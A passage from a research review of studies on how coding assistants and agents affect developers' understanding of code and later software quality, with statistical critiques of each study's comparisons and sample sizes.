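Agent users also understood their code better when the JavaScript file was shorter and contained a smaller proportion of comments. Shorter files may be easier to follow, but they also contain less to remember, and half the questions tested memory. The finding about comments is more surprising, because several students said comments had made the extension easier. One said comments showed where to add new features, but the code was still hard to understand as a whole because they hadn't reviewed it.

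The researchers recommend that agents discourage pasted prompts, encourage people to engage with each edit, and write more readable code. They didn't test any of these changes.

### Why students still preferred the agent

Students rated the agent as more helpful than the chatbot and said it took less effort, but agent users reported understanding their code less well. The students judged their own understanding fairly well, and their ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in comprehension scores. METR's developers, by contrast, misjudged their speed.

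Chatbot users still preferred the agent to the chatbot for future tasks. Asked how much they would like to use each option, from 1 to 5, they gave 4.1 to switching between the two, 3.9 to the agent, 2.7 to the chatbot and 1.9 to working without AI. They gave these ratings right after the first game, so they were comparing a chatbot that would not write their code with an agent they had not yet used in the study. One student asked what the point was of "learning all this" when the AI could build it. Another rarely reviewed the agent's work despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

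Students had little reason to value understanding here, since they would never have to maintain the game. However, RDEL's newsletter summary, *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, reports that 60% of the students in *Code with Me or for Me?* said they would still prefer GitHub Copilot to the agent for everyday work. Some felt that the agent's changes were hidden or hard to control. But Copilot also writes code for its users, so choosing it over an agent takes much less extra effort than choosing a chatbot that only helps with syntax.

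### How far the chatbot resembles a real one

That difference also limits what the experiment can show about chat assistants. ChatGPT will write a whole game on request, and some people in the experiments by Shen and Tamkin and by Bergh and Vassar accepted such answers wholesale. The chatbot in *(Im)Paired Programming* worked more like a strict teaching assistant, and five students tried to talk it out of its restrictions. The experiment is therefore closer to a comparison between using an agent and writing code by hand with a syntax guide. It is good evidence that people remember and recognise code better when they write it, but it can't show whether people understand functions better when they paste them from an ordinary chatbot than when an agent inserts them.

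The agent also used an older model, GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025. Newer agents need less correction, which might lower understanding further, but they might also explain their work better or write clearer code. The project was small, with three files and just over a hundred lines of JavaScript, which a student could read in full in a few minutes.

In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) compared an agent with a full-strength chat assistant by having 24 developers change an existing codebase that was new to them. They tested GitHub Copilot's Ask mode, which answers questions, and its Agent mode, which makes the changes. Compared with Ask, Agent cut the average time by 61.7% and developers' reported workload by 57.4%, but the code wasn't significantly more correct. Developers went from working with the assistant to passively supervising it, which the researchers worry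 will erode developers' skills. Like Schutz and colleagues, Appelt and Glauben didn't test understanding.

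## Understanding and changing someone else's code with AI help

Developers spend much of their time changing code that other people wrote, which researchers call brownfield work. AI might help them understand this code instead of replacing their understanding, because they have to make sense of it anyway and an assistant can explain it. Four experiments tested students on unfamiliar code that they had read or changed with and without AI. None found a clear difference in average understanding, but they were too small to rule out a moderate one.

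### Adding a feature to an unfamiliar application

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add two features, one involving distances and the other pictures, to a sports web application with about 3,800 lines of code. For each feature, students had up to 30 minutes to add the form elements, make them respond to the user and save the data, and 13 automated tests checked the result. Students used GitHub Copilot for only one of the two features.

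After each session, students answered eight questions about the codebase, worth 15 points in total. The questions asked, for example, which files a change would affect, where to look for the cause of a bug, and how the application would behave if someone removed a block of code.

| Average result | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first step | 10.5 minutes | 21.4 minutes |
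| Tests passed (of 13) | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Comprehension score | 48% | 52% |

The differences in speed and tests passed were statistically significant, but the difference in comprehension was not (p = 0.59). Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher.

All the students worked without Copilot first, because the researchers wanted to see how they normally programmed. By the second session they already knew the application, which probably accounts for some of the improvement in speed and tests. Familiarity should also have raised their comprehension scores. If it raised them by five percentage points and Copilot lowered them by nine (both figures are invented), the result would be the four-point drop in the table. But the students may also have been tired in the second session, which would make Copilot look worse than it was.

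### Finishing a change without a mental model

The application's profile form depends on three functions, `reset`, `populate` and `update`. One test question asked how they work together when a user edits a profile. A student who adds a profile picture by hand would probably have to find these functions and work out which of them need to handle the picture. If the student missed one, the form might show an old picture or fail to save a new one, and fixing the bug would teach them how the functions are connected.

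A student with Copilot can paste in the requirements, copy its code into the project and run the tests. They need to know what the feature should do to judge the result, but not how the three functions produce that behaviour. One student passed all 13 tests by copying the first solution Copilot gave, then scored 5 out of 15 on comprehension. Another passed 11 tests by pasting in the requirements and said, "I don't gain the understanding."

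Among the students using Copilot, those who passed more tests did not understand the code better. The correlation between tests passed and understanding was slightly negative (−0.29) and not statistically significant. Ten of the 15 said Copilot had not helped them understand the codebase, and several said they had used it only to produce code.

The researchers also checked whether some kinds of understanding suffered more than others. Students who gained the most tests with Copilot tended to do worse on predicting the effect of removing code (a correlation of −0.57) and better on knowing what to change and where (0.50). This pattern is plausible for people who can direct an assistant without following its work, but neither correlation remained significant after the researchers corrected for comparing five types of question. The paper's abstract mistakenly labels the two correlations as p-values.

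### Going back to the code

Qiao and colleagues labelled screen recordings of the Copilot sessions and compared the eight students who understood most with the seven who understood least. The first group averaged 10.1 points out of 15, and the second averaged 4.5.

| Behaviour with Copilot | Higher comprehension | Lower comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Times they went from writing code to viewing code | 10.8 | 2.3 |
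| Chance that viewing code came next after writing it | 41% | 20% |
| Share of time writing code | 20.6% | 10.7% |
| Share of time viewing Copilot's responses | 8.2% | 24.0% |

"Writing" included pasting Copilot's code and accepting its suggestions. The researchers call the movement between writing and viewing a verification loop, and emphasise that the stronger group went from writing to viewing 4.7 times as often as the weaker group. The stronger group also switched between activities more often in general, so a fairer comparison is the chance of looking at code straight after writing some, which was about twice as high in that group.

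A student who goes back to the code can compare what Copilot wrote with what they expected. But better programmers may check more and understand more, whichever tool they use. The researchers acknowledge this and call their advice to inspect generated code repeatedly a hypothesis. Reading Copilot's answers was not enough by itself, since the students who spent the most time on them understood the least.

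### Reaction times while reading code

These students' goal was to finish a feature. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, published November 2026) instead asked 20 computer science students only to read and understand six pieces of Java, each about 30, 45 or 70 lines long. For three of the pieces, students could ask Google's Gemini chatbot about the code. They then lost access to the chatbot and answered four multiple-choice questions with the code still visible.

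The researchers measured mental load with a method common in studies of distracted driving. A small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button worn on the thumb as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly when another task takes more of their attention. The researchers excluded periods when students were typing, because typing could physically delay the press.

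Students' reactions were 11.2% slower in the tasks with AI. They were 12.7% slower while students read the code and 6.9% slower during the quiz, when nobody had AI (p = 0.007). These figures measure delay in pressing a button, so they are not percentage differences in effort.

White and colleagues think students with AI had to manage the chatbot as well as read the code. They had to decide what to ask, look back and forth between two screens and compare the answers with the code. Half the students rarely or never used AI for coding, so inexperience may have added to their mental load. The electrode readings from students using agents also suggested that delegating work can raise mental load.

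The slower reactions during the quiz are more interesting because students no longer had the chatbot. White and colleagues suggest that students had built weaker mental models with its help, so they had to work harder to answer. About a quarter said they had let the AI's explanations replace reading the code, so some may have been reading parts of it closely for the first time during the quiz. But students may also have been tired from the more demanding reading phase. The researchers acknowledge that a higher load isn't always harmful, since it can reflect deeper engagement.

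Quiz scores were nearly identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without (p = 0.982). The questions were too easy to reveal much, as students got perfect scores on half of the quizzes with AI and 58% of those without. Students who found the 70 lines of Java easy to follow also had little to gain from an explanation.

The students' ratings of workload and task difficulty, which they gave after each quiz, didn't differ significantly between conditions either (p = 0.18 and 0.16). White and colleagues conclude that students didn't notice the added effort. This may be true, but each student gave about 400 usable button presses and only six sets of ratings, so the ratings could easily have missed a difference that showed up in the button presses.

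### Ten students thinking aloud

A 70-line snippet fits on a screen or two, but developers usually have to find the relevant lines in a much larger codebase. In a paper titled *ChatGPT*, Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026) asked ten advanced students with some industry experience to repair user registration in a 35,000-line web application, a change that involved five files. Five students, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT and the web, and the other five could use only the web. All ten had up to three hours and said what they were thinking as they worked.

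Three of the five students with ChatGPT finished the change, compared with one of the five without it. Researchers then rated each student's understanding from their answers to questions and a sketch of the system's structure. Each group had one student with high understanding, three with medium and one with low. Two of the three medium-rated students with ChatGPT finished, but none of the three without it did, so ChatGPT may have helped people complete a change they only partly understood.

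Ten students are too few to establish this. If four of them would have finished regardless of the tool, chance alone would put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time.

Students spent about two thirds of their time understanding the problem, both with ChatGPT (69%) and without it (67%). That time included asking questions, reading code and searching for information, so students could divide it differently. All five students without ChatGPT outlined the steps of their change. Of the five with ChatGPT, only one did, two had ChatGPT plan for them, and two never made an outline.

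The recordings also show why ChatGPT's explanations could help one student and mislead another. One student misread correct advice and edited the wrong function, but kept asking and eventually understood the mistake. Another pasted in a snippet, and ChatGPT misidentified which layer of the application it came from. The student followed the advice, moved on, and later spent an hour looking for the fault. A third described the system wrongly in the prompt and received suggestions based on the same error. ChatGPT had only the information the students gave it, so they needed some understanding of the codebase to get a reliable explanation of it.

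### A second task without AI

Much of the same team ran a larger experiment on a very similar application. In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), 21 students added user registration, 11 with ChatGPT and ten with only ordinary web resources. All of them then added a login feature without AI or the web. The login task had the same structure as the first but needed different code, so it tested whether students could apply what they had learned.

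Six of the 11 students with ChatGPT finished the registration task, as did four of the ten without it. One student with ChatGPT and two without it finished the login task. Comprehension scores after the work averaged 0.59 with ChatGPT and 0.62 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers argue that these averages hide differences in how much people rely on AI. They used recordings, chat logs, questionnaires and test results to sort the students into three groups. "Self-sufficient" developers could understand, plan and make the change themselves. "Understanding-gated" developers could understand and plan the change but needed AI to make it. "AI-steered" developers let the AI lead or did not know how to proceed without it.

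| Group | Students | Comprehension | Finished registration | Finished login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient | 3 | 0.73 | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding-gated | 10 | 0.76 | 3 | 0 |
| AI-steered | 8 | 0.36 | 4 | 0 |

Five of the AI-steered students could use ChatGPT for the registration task, and four of them finished it. None of the four could then add the login feature alone.

However, the gap in comprehension comes partly from how the researchers formed the groups. They classified students partly by their sketches and test answers, so a student who drew a poor sketch was more likely to end up in the AI-steered group. Three of that group's eight members didn't have ChatGPT for the first task, so their low scores can't be an effect of using it in the experiment. Alakmeh and colleagues say prior expertise is a major factor in how much people rely on AI.

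The two larger groups didn't differ on the login task either. None of the understanding-gated students finished it, although they understood the code about as well as the self-sufficient ones. They often lacked fluency in the programming tools. Understanding the code wasn't enough to make the change by hand, and judging by the totals, ChatGPT didn't make up for this. Only one of the five understanding-gated students with ChatGPT finished the registration task, compared with two of the five without it. Many of those with ChatGPT lost time evaluating and debugging its suggestions, while the AI-steered students simply pasted them in.

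### What "no significant difference" means

A null result means that chance could easily have produced the difference a study found. It does not show that the true difference is zero. In White and colleagues' quiz, the p-value of 0.982 means that if AI had no effect, a difference at least as large as the tiny one they found would occur about 98% of the time. It does not mean there is a 98% chance that AI had no effect.

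A confidence interval is more informative because it shows which effects are still plausible. For the comprehension scores that Alakmeh and colleagues report, a rough 95% interval is

−0.03 ± 2.1 × √(0.23² ÷ 11 + 0.26² ÷ 10) ≈ −0.03 ± 0.23

where 0.23 and 0.26 are the standard deviations of the two groups. On average, ChatGPT could have lowered scores by 26 percentage points or raised them by 20, and the experiment would not be surprising in either case.

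| Study | Difference in comprehension with AI | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot on a sports application | −4 points | −15 to +7 |
| Chatbot while reading Java | 0 points | −10 to +9 |
| ChatGPT on a web application | −3 points | −26 to +20 |

The first two intervals are approximate because they depend on how consistent each person's scores were. For the Copilot study, the calculation assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a student's two scores. For the Java study, it treats all the quizzes as independent.

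The Copilot result does rule out a rise in comprehension proportional to the rise in tests passed. Students passed 71% more tests with Copilot, and a proportional rise would have taken their comprehension from 52% to about 89%. An increase that large is far outside the interval, although a gain of a few points is not.

All three intervals also include the loss of about six points that Martin-Lopez and colleagues found when they questioned people about their own programs. The tests differ, so six points is only a guide to what a realistic effect might be. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by comparing two separate groups, researchers need roughly

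people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

With a standard deviation of 24.5 points, as in the ChatGPT study, that means about 270 people per group. Comparing each person with themselves can reduce the number considerably, but 15 or 20 people would still usually be too few.

To show that AI makes no practical difference, researchers have to decide in advance what size of loss would matter, then collect enough data to rule it out. If a five-point loss matters, the whole interval for the effect has to lie between −5 and +5. None of these studies comes close to meeting that standard. White and colleagues correctly describe their result as an absence of evidence for a benefit, rather than evidence that AI has none.

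### Explanations as a reading aid

The students in the Copilot study mostly used AI to write code. Tools designed to explain code have produced better results. The literature review by Qiao and colleagues, which covers 31 studies from 2022 to 2024, includes two especially relevant experiments.

Yan and colleagues tested Ivie, a tool that displays short explanations beside code that an AI has just generated. Programmers answered 90.2% of yes-or-no questions correctly with Ivie and 65.0% with a GPT chatbot in the code editor. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 80% of the answers with Ivie and 30% with the chatbot. They also answered faster with Ivie. The gain is large, but both tools used AI. The experiment therefore shows that how a tool presents its explanations matters, not that people understand more with AI than without it. With Ivie, a reader can check an explanation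 against the line beside it, whereas White and colleagues' students had to look between two screens.

Nam and colleagues tested GILT, a tool that explains highlighted code without requiring a prompt. Developers completed 0.47 more subtasks on average with GILT than with a search engine. Professionals completed 0.57 more, but students showed no significant improvement. The review treats the gain in completed subtasks as evidence of better understanding, but also says the tool did not improve students' understanding of the code. As with Copilot, developers may have completed more work without understanding the code better. Professionals may gain more because they know which lines to ask about and can tell when an explanation is wrong.

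Explanations also have to be accurate. Sarsa and colleagues found that 67% of an AI's line-by-line explanations were correct. Evaluators judged 95% of the explanations from CodeAid, a later tool for students, to be accurate. Balse and colleagues found at least one incorrect statement in half of an AI's explanations of faulty programs. Models have improved greatly since then, so these error rates are probably out of date.

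Better models still need context. When Santos and colleagues gave a model the surrounding code as well as an error message, the share of perfect fixes rose from 11% to 78%. Current agents can search a codebase for context themselves, which could prevent mistakes like the one that delayed a student in Anderson and colleagues' study by an hour. But they can't find unwritten knowledge, such as what the developers in METR's study knew about their own projects.

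AI can also make the code itself easier to read. Nazari and colleagues built NomNom, which suggests names for functions in automatically generated code. Of the developers who judged its names, 76% found them appropriate and helpful, compared with 2% for a simpler AI method. If NomNom works equally well on old code, it could help with the meaningless names that Xia and colleagues found in many long reading sessions.

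Most of the favourable evidence is about what people thought of the explanations. Of the 31 studies, 26 collected opinions and only eight measured how well people performed. Students often rate AI explanations as clear and useful and prefer them to their own, but a clear explanation can also make someone feel they no longer need to read the code. One student in White and colleagues' study said the AI's long answers took more time to read and left out vital information that was in the code.

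## What happens to software quality afterwards

The students in those four experiments changed code that already existed when the study began. Developers increasingly inherit code that a colleague wrote with AI, and if AI lowers quality, that code should be harder to maintain. Researchers tested this directly in one controlled experiment and found no clear harm. Larger studies of open-source projects have found more complexity, more automated warnings or more follow-up edits where people used AI, but they can't show whether a loss of understanding was the cause.

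### Handing code to another developer

Borg and colleagues ran the experiment for *Echoes of AI* between October 2024 and January 2025, before coding agents were common. They used RecipeFinder, a Java web application with about 2,500 lines of code. In the first phase, developers added a feature with or without AI. In the second, new developers each received one of the finished solutions at random and extended it without AI.

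Of 449 volunteers, 151 submitted a solution that passed the acceptance tests, and 95% of the 151 were professional developers. The first phase produced 39 solutions with AI and 37 without it. In the second phase, 40 developers extended AI-assisted code and 35 extended code written without AI.

The 30.7% saving in median time with AI comes from the first phase, in which the researchers didn't assign AI at random. They gave it to volunteers who already used it and liked working with it, because people told to give up their usual tools may break the rules. The AI group had more Java beginners, which should have slowed it down, and more practice with AI, which should have sped it up. Using a model, the researchers estimated the saving for habitual AI users at 56% in one part of the paper and 60% in another.

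The second phase was a proper randomised trial, and it found no significant difference on any of its four measures.

| Second-phase result | Extending AI-assisted code | Extending code written without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 min | 173 min | −37 min (−90 to +38) |
| Average CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
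| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

CodeHealth is a score that falls when code contains "code smells", patterns such as deeply nested conditions that make the code harder to read or change. The company CodeScene developed the score, and the experiment's lead author works there. Test coverage is the share of lines of code that the automated tests run.

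The interval for time is wide, so developers who inherited AI-assisted code could have been anywhere from much faster to 38 minutes slower. Those 38 minutes are more than a fifth of the other group's median. The researchers had calculated that they needed 128 people in this phase but got 75. With 75, an effect had to be fairly large, about two thirds of a standard deviation, for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Nearly half of all participants also took breaks, so the researchers replaced many of the recorded times with participants' own estimates.

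Borg and colleagues added a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a starting assumption about which effects are plausible and gives a probability for each. Code that a habitual AI user had written with AI had a CodeHealth score 0.10 higher after someone else extended it (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19). This result held whether the researchers started from an optimistic or a pessimistic assumption. The estimated 12.6% time saving for the second developer depended on the starting assumption, and the probability of any saving fell from 76% to under 40% with the pessimistic one.

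The CodeHealth gain is small, but it is an average over about 50 files, most of which developers had little reason to change. Having an advanced Java developer rather than a beginner write the first version made a bigger difference (0.16). Only 16 of the people who used AI in the first phase were habitual users, so the gain comes from few people and may be due more to them than to AI.

The handover experiment also leaves out the effect that most of this report concerns. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people found bugs faster in code they had written by hand, largely because they remembered it. In the handover experiment, the person who remembered the code was no longer involved in either group. The trial therefore tests whether AI-assisted code is harder for a stranger to extend, and provides little evidence about teams that maintain their own generated code. It did not measure comprehension,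 and the change was small enough that one participant needed fewer than ten lines.

The amount of code may matter more than its style. Four AI users added more than 2,000 lines in the first phase, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One of the four added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a styling library. The median AI user added only 123 lines, so additions this large were unusual in late 2024, but agents make them much easier.

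### Comparing change with change

To study agents in ordinary projects, researchers have to work without random assignment. A common method is difference-in-differences. It compares how much adopting projects changed with how much similar projects changed over the same period without adopting:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

In an invented example, the adopters' code goes from 200 automated warnings to 260, and the other projects' code from 180 to 210. The adopters gained 60 warnings, but 30 of those might have come anyway, so the estimated effect is 30. Because projects differ in size, researchers usually compare changes in logarithms, which reflect proportional growth. The adopters' warnings grew by a factor of 1.30 and the others' by 1.17, and 1.30 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 1.11, an effect of about 11%.

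Like the comparison of JetBrains logs, this one accounts for lasting differences between the groups but assumes that both would have changed at the same rate without adoption. Researchers therefore check whether the groups were changing at the same rate before adoption.

### Complexity after agents arrive

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents*, applied this method to open-source projects on GitHub. They dated adoption from the first pull request written by an agent, and kept only projects with at least ten such pull requests. They split these projects into two groups. The first had 401 projects with no trace of an AI code editor before or after adoption. The second had 117 projects whose configuration files showed that developers had already been using an editor-based assistant such as Cursor.

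The researchers measured quality with SonarQube, which scans code without running it, counts warnings about suspicious code, and scores "cognitive complexity", roughly how hard the branches and loops are to follow. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Change after adopting an agent | No earlier AI editor (95% interval) | Earlier AI editor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
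| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% (+23 to +51) | +3% (−14 to +23) |
| Lines added | +77% (+44 to +116) | −6% (−35 to +36) |
| Automated warnings | +18% (+7 to +29) | +19% (−5 to +49) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% (+20 to +51) | +43% (+14 to +79) |

Projects new to AI produced a lot more code. Those that already had an AI editor got a short burst of extra commits, but the estimated effect had turned negative by the sixth month. Complexity rose in both groups. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as debt caused by agents, which remains after the gain in speed has gone.

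The result for projects that already used an AI editor is more interesting because it suggests that complexity can grow without a matching growth in code, but it is also less reliable. Complexity in those projects was already significantly higher than in the comparison projects two months before the agent's first pull request. Either developers were using agents before leaving any visible trace, or these projects were becoming more complex for other reasons. The researchers call the early differences concerning but don't consider them a sustained trend.

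Good comparison projects were probably scarce too. The researchers built a model that predicted from a project's age and activity how likely it was to adopt an agent, then matched projects with similar predictions. The model told adopters and non-adopters apart very well, scoring 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, which means few non-adopters could closely resemble an adopter. The 117 projects with an earlier AI editor shared only 73 comparison projects.

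An earlier study of just over 800 projects, by He and colleagues, found much the same after developers adopted Cursor, with a temporary rise in speed and a lasting rise in complexity. The agent study, which He also co-wrote, copied most of the earlier method, which is partly why the two agree. The Cursor study can't rule out user error, because the researchers had no record of how carefully anyone wrote prompts or reviewed the results. Bowley (2025), in *AI Is still making code worse*, argues that it does, since complexity grew faster even after the researchers accounted for the amount of code added, but careless use across many projects would look the same.

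### Code that carries an AI label

A second approach is to find individual pieces of AI-written code. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments crediting an AI, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched 36,855 functions and other small units, and 7,471 whole files, with code of similar length from the same project. The comparison code dated from before the project's first labelled use of AI, so people had most likely written it.

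Most differences were tiny across 77 measures of size, structure, style and security. The AI code had more comments and fewer security and quality alerts, at 10.0 per thousand lines against 13.6 in the comparison code. The two were level on high-risk alerts. The AI code also had fewer duplicated lines, at 14% against 28%. This conflicts with the handover experiment, where 23% of AI users introduced new duplication in the first phase, compared with 11% of the others. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant change in duplication.

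The AI code differed little from other code in the first week, but within 30 and 90 days developers had edited it more often and more people had worked on it. It was also slightly more likely to need a fix. The averages were low, so the extra work fell on a small part of the code.

Mao and colleagues interpret this as a shift of effort from writing to maintenance. Another possible explanation is that they took their comparison code from periods when the project had nearly reached its final size and was changing little, while the AI code could come from any period. Code from a quiet period will attract fewer edits whoever wrote it. Developers who openly label AI code may also be unusually careful, which would help explain the good scores for structure.

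In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) identified AI-written commits by traces the tools leave in a project's history, such as an agent's name or email address on a commit, rather than by comments. They found 302,600 such commits in 6,299 projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. They scanned the changed files before and after each commit, and counted an issue as new only if it was on a line the commit had changed.

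The analysis found 484,366 issues, of which 89.3% were code smells rather than faults in behaviour or security. Depending on the assistant, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue, and those commits had roughly 11 to 21 issues each. Of the issues that could be tracked, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project.

It is hard to say whether 22.7% is a lot, because the figure covers only AI-written commits, and people leave code smells in place too. An issue can also disappear because someone deleted the file, and an issue from last month has had less time to disappear than one from last year. The method is better at showing what the problems look like. In librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant without defining it. The program failed when it reached that line, and it took more than three weeks for a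 maintainer to add the definition. Running the line once would have been enough to catch the error, even without a deep understanding of the code.

### From lines written to software released

Warnings and complexity scores don't measure what users see, which is the software a team releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from the lines they changed to the versions they released. They combined public activity with confidential records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

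The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year would probably have included unidentified AI users. The table shows how much more adopters did 21 to 30 weeks after starting, relative to their own earlier level and their match.

| Tool | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
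|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |

The gains shrink at almost every step towards a finished product. The 20% gain in releases is an average across tools, with 29% for Claude Code and close to zero for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex.

Some of the increase may not be due to AI, because developers often pick up a new tool when they are about to be busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. That is well below the 109% rise for agents but larger than the 20% rise in releases. The placebo tests also showed much smaller effects than AI at later stages, so Docker's effect on commits can't simply be subtracted from AI's effect on releases.

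The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as review. If output at one stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is how heavily the stage depends on the one before, and σ is how easily extra code can replace human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which is low, so ρ is −3. If θ is one half, for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, because reviewers and release managers become the limit.

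That could be good for quality, since it would mean people still hold back code they haven't checked. But the model assumes that unreviewed AI code has no value, while half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues admitted approving code they didn't fully understand. Reviewers can also get through more code by reading each change less closely, and release counts don't show whether they did.

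Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only from how people responded to finished apps. New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces they examined, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them, and a growing share of new apps attract almost no users. This could be because the extra apps are poor or because users haven't discovered them yet.

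### Evidence from companies that sell measurement

GitClear, which sells software for analysing code changes, counts how much code developers rewrite soon after adding it. Bowley says the Cursor study shows broadly the pattern that GitClear had reported for 2024. GitClear benefits if managers worry about code quality, which is a reason to check its counts against independent work. A rewritten line may have been faulty, but agents also rewrite their own lines when they build a feature in several passes, and developers do the same when they improve a first draft.

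Multitudes, a New Zealand company that helps firms track their engineers' work, studied more than 500 developers. According to Scientific American, the developers merged 27.2% more pull requests on average, and there were signs that AI could lengthen working hours as well as raise output. Multitudes has an interest in selling such tracking, but the finding about hours does not promote AI.

### From reading to understanding to quality

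The worry behind much of this research is that developers who use AI read less of their code, so they understand it less, and the software gets worse as a result. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but usually in different groups of people.

| Study | Reading | Understanding | What happened to the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Vibe Paradox* | Share of cycles with code reading | Not tested | Not followed |
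| *Beyond the Prompt* | Time viewing code | Explanations | Tests passed in the same session |
| *Faster but Not Wiser* | Time viewing code | Questions about the codebase | Tests passed in the same session |
| *(Im)Paired Programming* | How students accepted edits | Questions about their own code | An extension straight afterwards |
| *Echoes of AI* | Not recorded | Not tested | An extension by someone else |
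| Agarwal and colleagues | Not recorded | Not tested | Warnings and complexity over months |
| Mao and colleagues | Not recorded | Not tested | Edits and fixes over 90 days |

How much AI reduces reading depends on the tool. The people who read the most code may also understand it best only because they are better programmers. There is firmer evidence that using AI reduces understanding, because it lowered scores on tests of understanding in several randomized trials, whether or not reduced reading was the reason.

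The last step, from understanding code to software quality, has the least evidence. Sankaranarayanan came closest to testing it. Novices who had to explain AI code were better at repairing it later, but they had explained the part that contained the fault. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, agent users had a weaker understanding, but this didn't show in how well they extended their games. Many of Alakmeh and colleagues' students understood the code but couldn't change it by hand.

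No study discussed here tested developers' understanding of their code and then counted the defects that later appeared in it. Such a study would have to randomly assign developers to do real tasks with or without AI, test them on the resulting code, and follow that code for months. It would be expensive, and METR's experience suggests that many developers would now refuse to work without AI.

Martin-Lopez and colleagues found that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points. If lost understanding alone caused the 18% rise in warnings in open-source projects, each lost point would have to add about 3% more warnings. That seems like a large effect for one cause, though the calculation is rough because the two figures come from very different people and tools.

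### Other reasons why quality might fall

The increase in warnings could come from the amount of code rather than its quality. When projects with no earlier AI editor adopted an agent, they added 77% more lines a month, and a larger program usually has more warnings even if each line is as good as before. The analysis adjusted for the size of the codebase, but adopting an agent changes that size, so the adjustment can mislead. Size also doesn't easily explain why some projects became more complex without adding more code. AI changes aren't always large, either. The AI commits that Mao and colleagues found through comments were smaller than the human ones, perhaps because developers tend to label a borrowed function but not a whole feature.

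Reviewers may also be overloaded. If a developer's output rose by the averages for agents in the study by Demirer and colleagues (741% more lines and 65% more pull requests), each pull request would contain about five times as many lines. A reviewer who spent the same time on each pull request would have about a fifth as long for each line. Quality could then fall even if the author understood every change, because reviewers would catch fewer mistakes. Longer hours would add to this, since tired people miss things.

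The AI may simply write worse code in some respects. Mao and colleagues found relatively more error-handling warnings in AI code. A developer who fully understands such code may still leave it alone because it works. This would also explain why results differ between tools and years, and why findings about 2024 and 2025 models may not hold for those of late 2026.

Lower code quality could also be the cause of lower understanding rather than the result. Years before AI assistants, Xia and colleagues traced many of the longest reading sessions to missing comments and meaningless names. If agents make a codebase more complex, developers will understand it less well however carefully they read it, and telling them to read more would not fix the underlying problem.

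Researchers could distinguish between these explanations because they predict different results. If overloaded reviewers are the problem, defects should rise most in teams where each reviewer's load has grown most, and smaller pull requests should help. If the problem is the way AI writes code, developers new to the code should find it as hard to change as its author does. If lost understanding matters, authors who generated their code should lose the advantage that authors normally have over newcomers. The handover experiment tested only newcomers. Adding developers who return to their own code some weeks later, some of whom wrote it with AI and some without, would test the third prediction directly.
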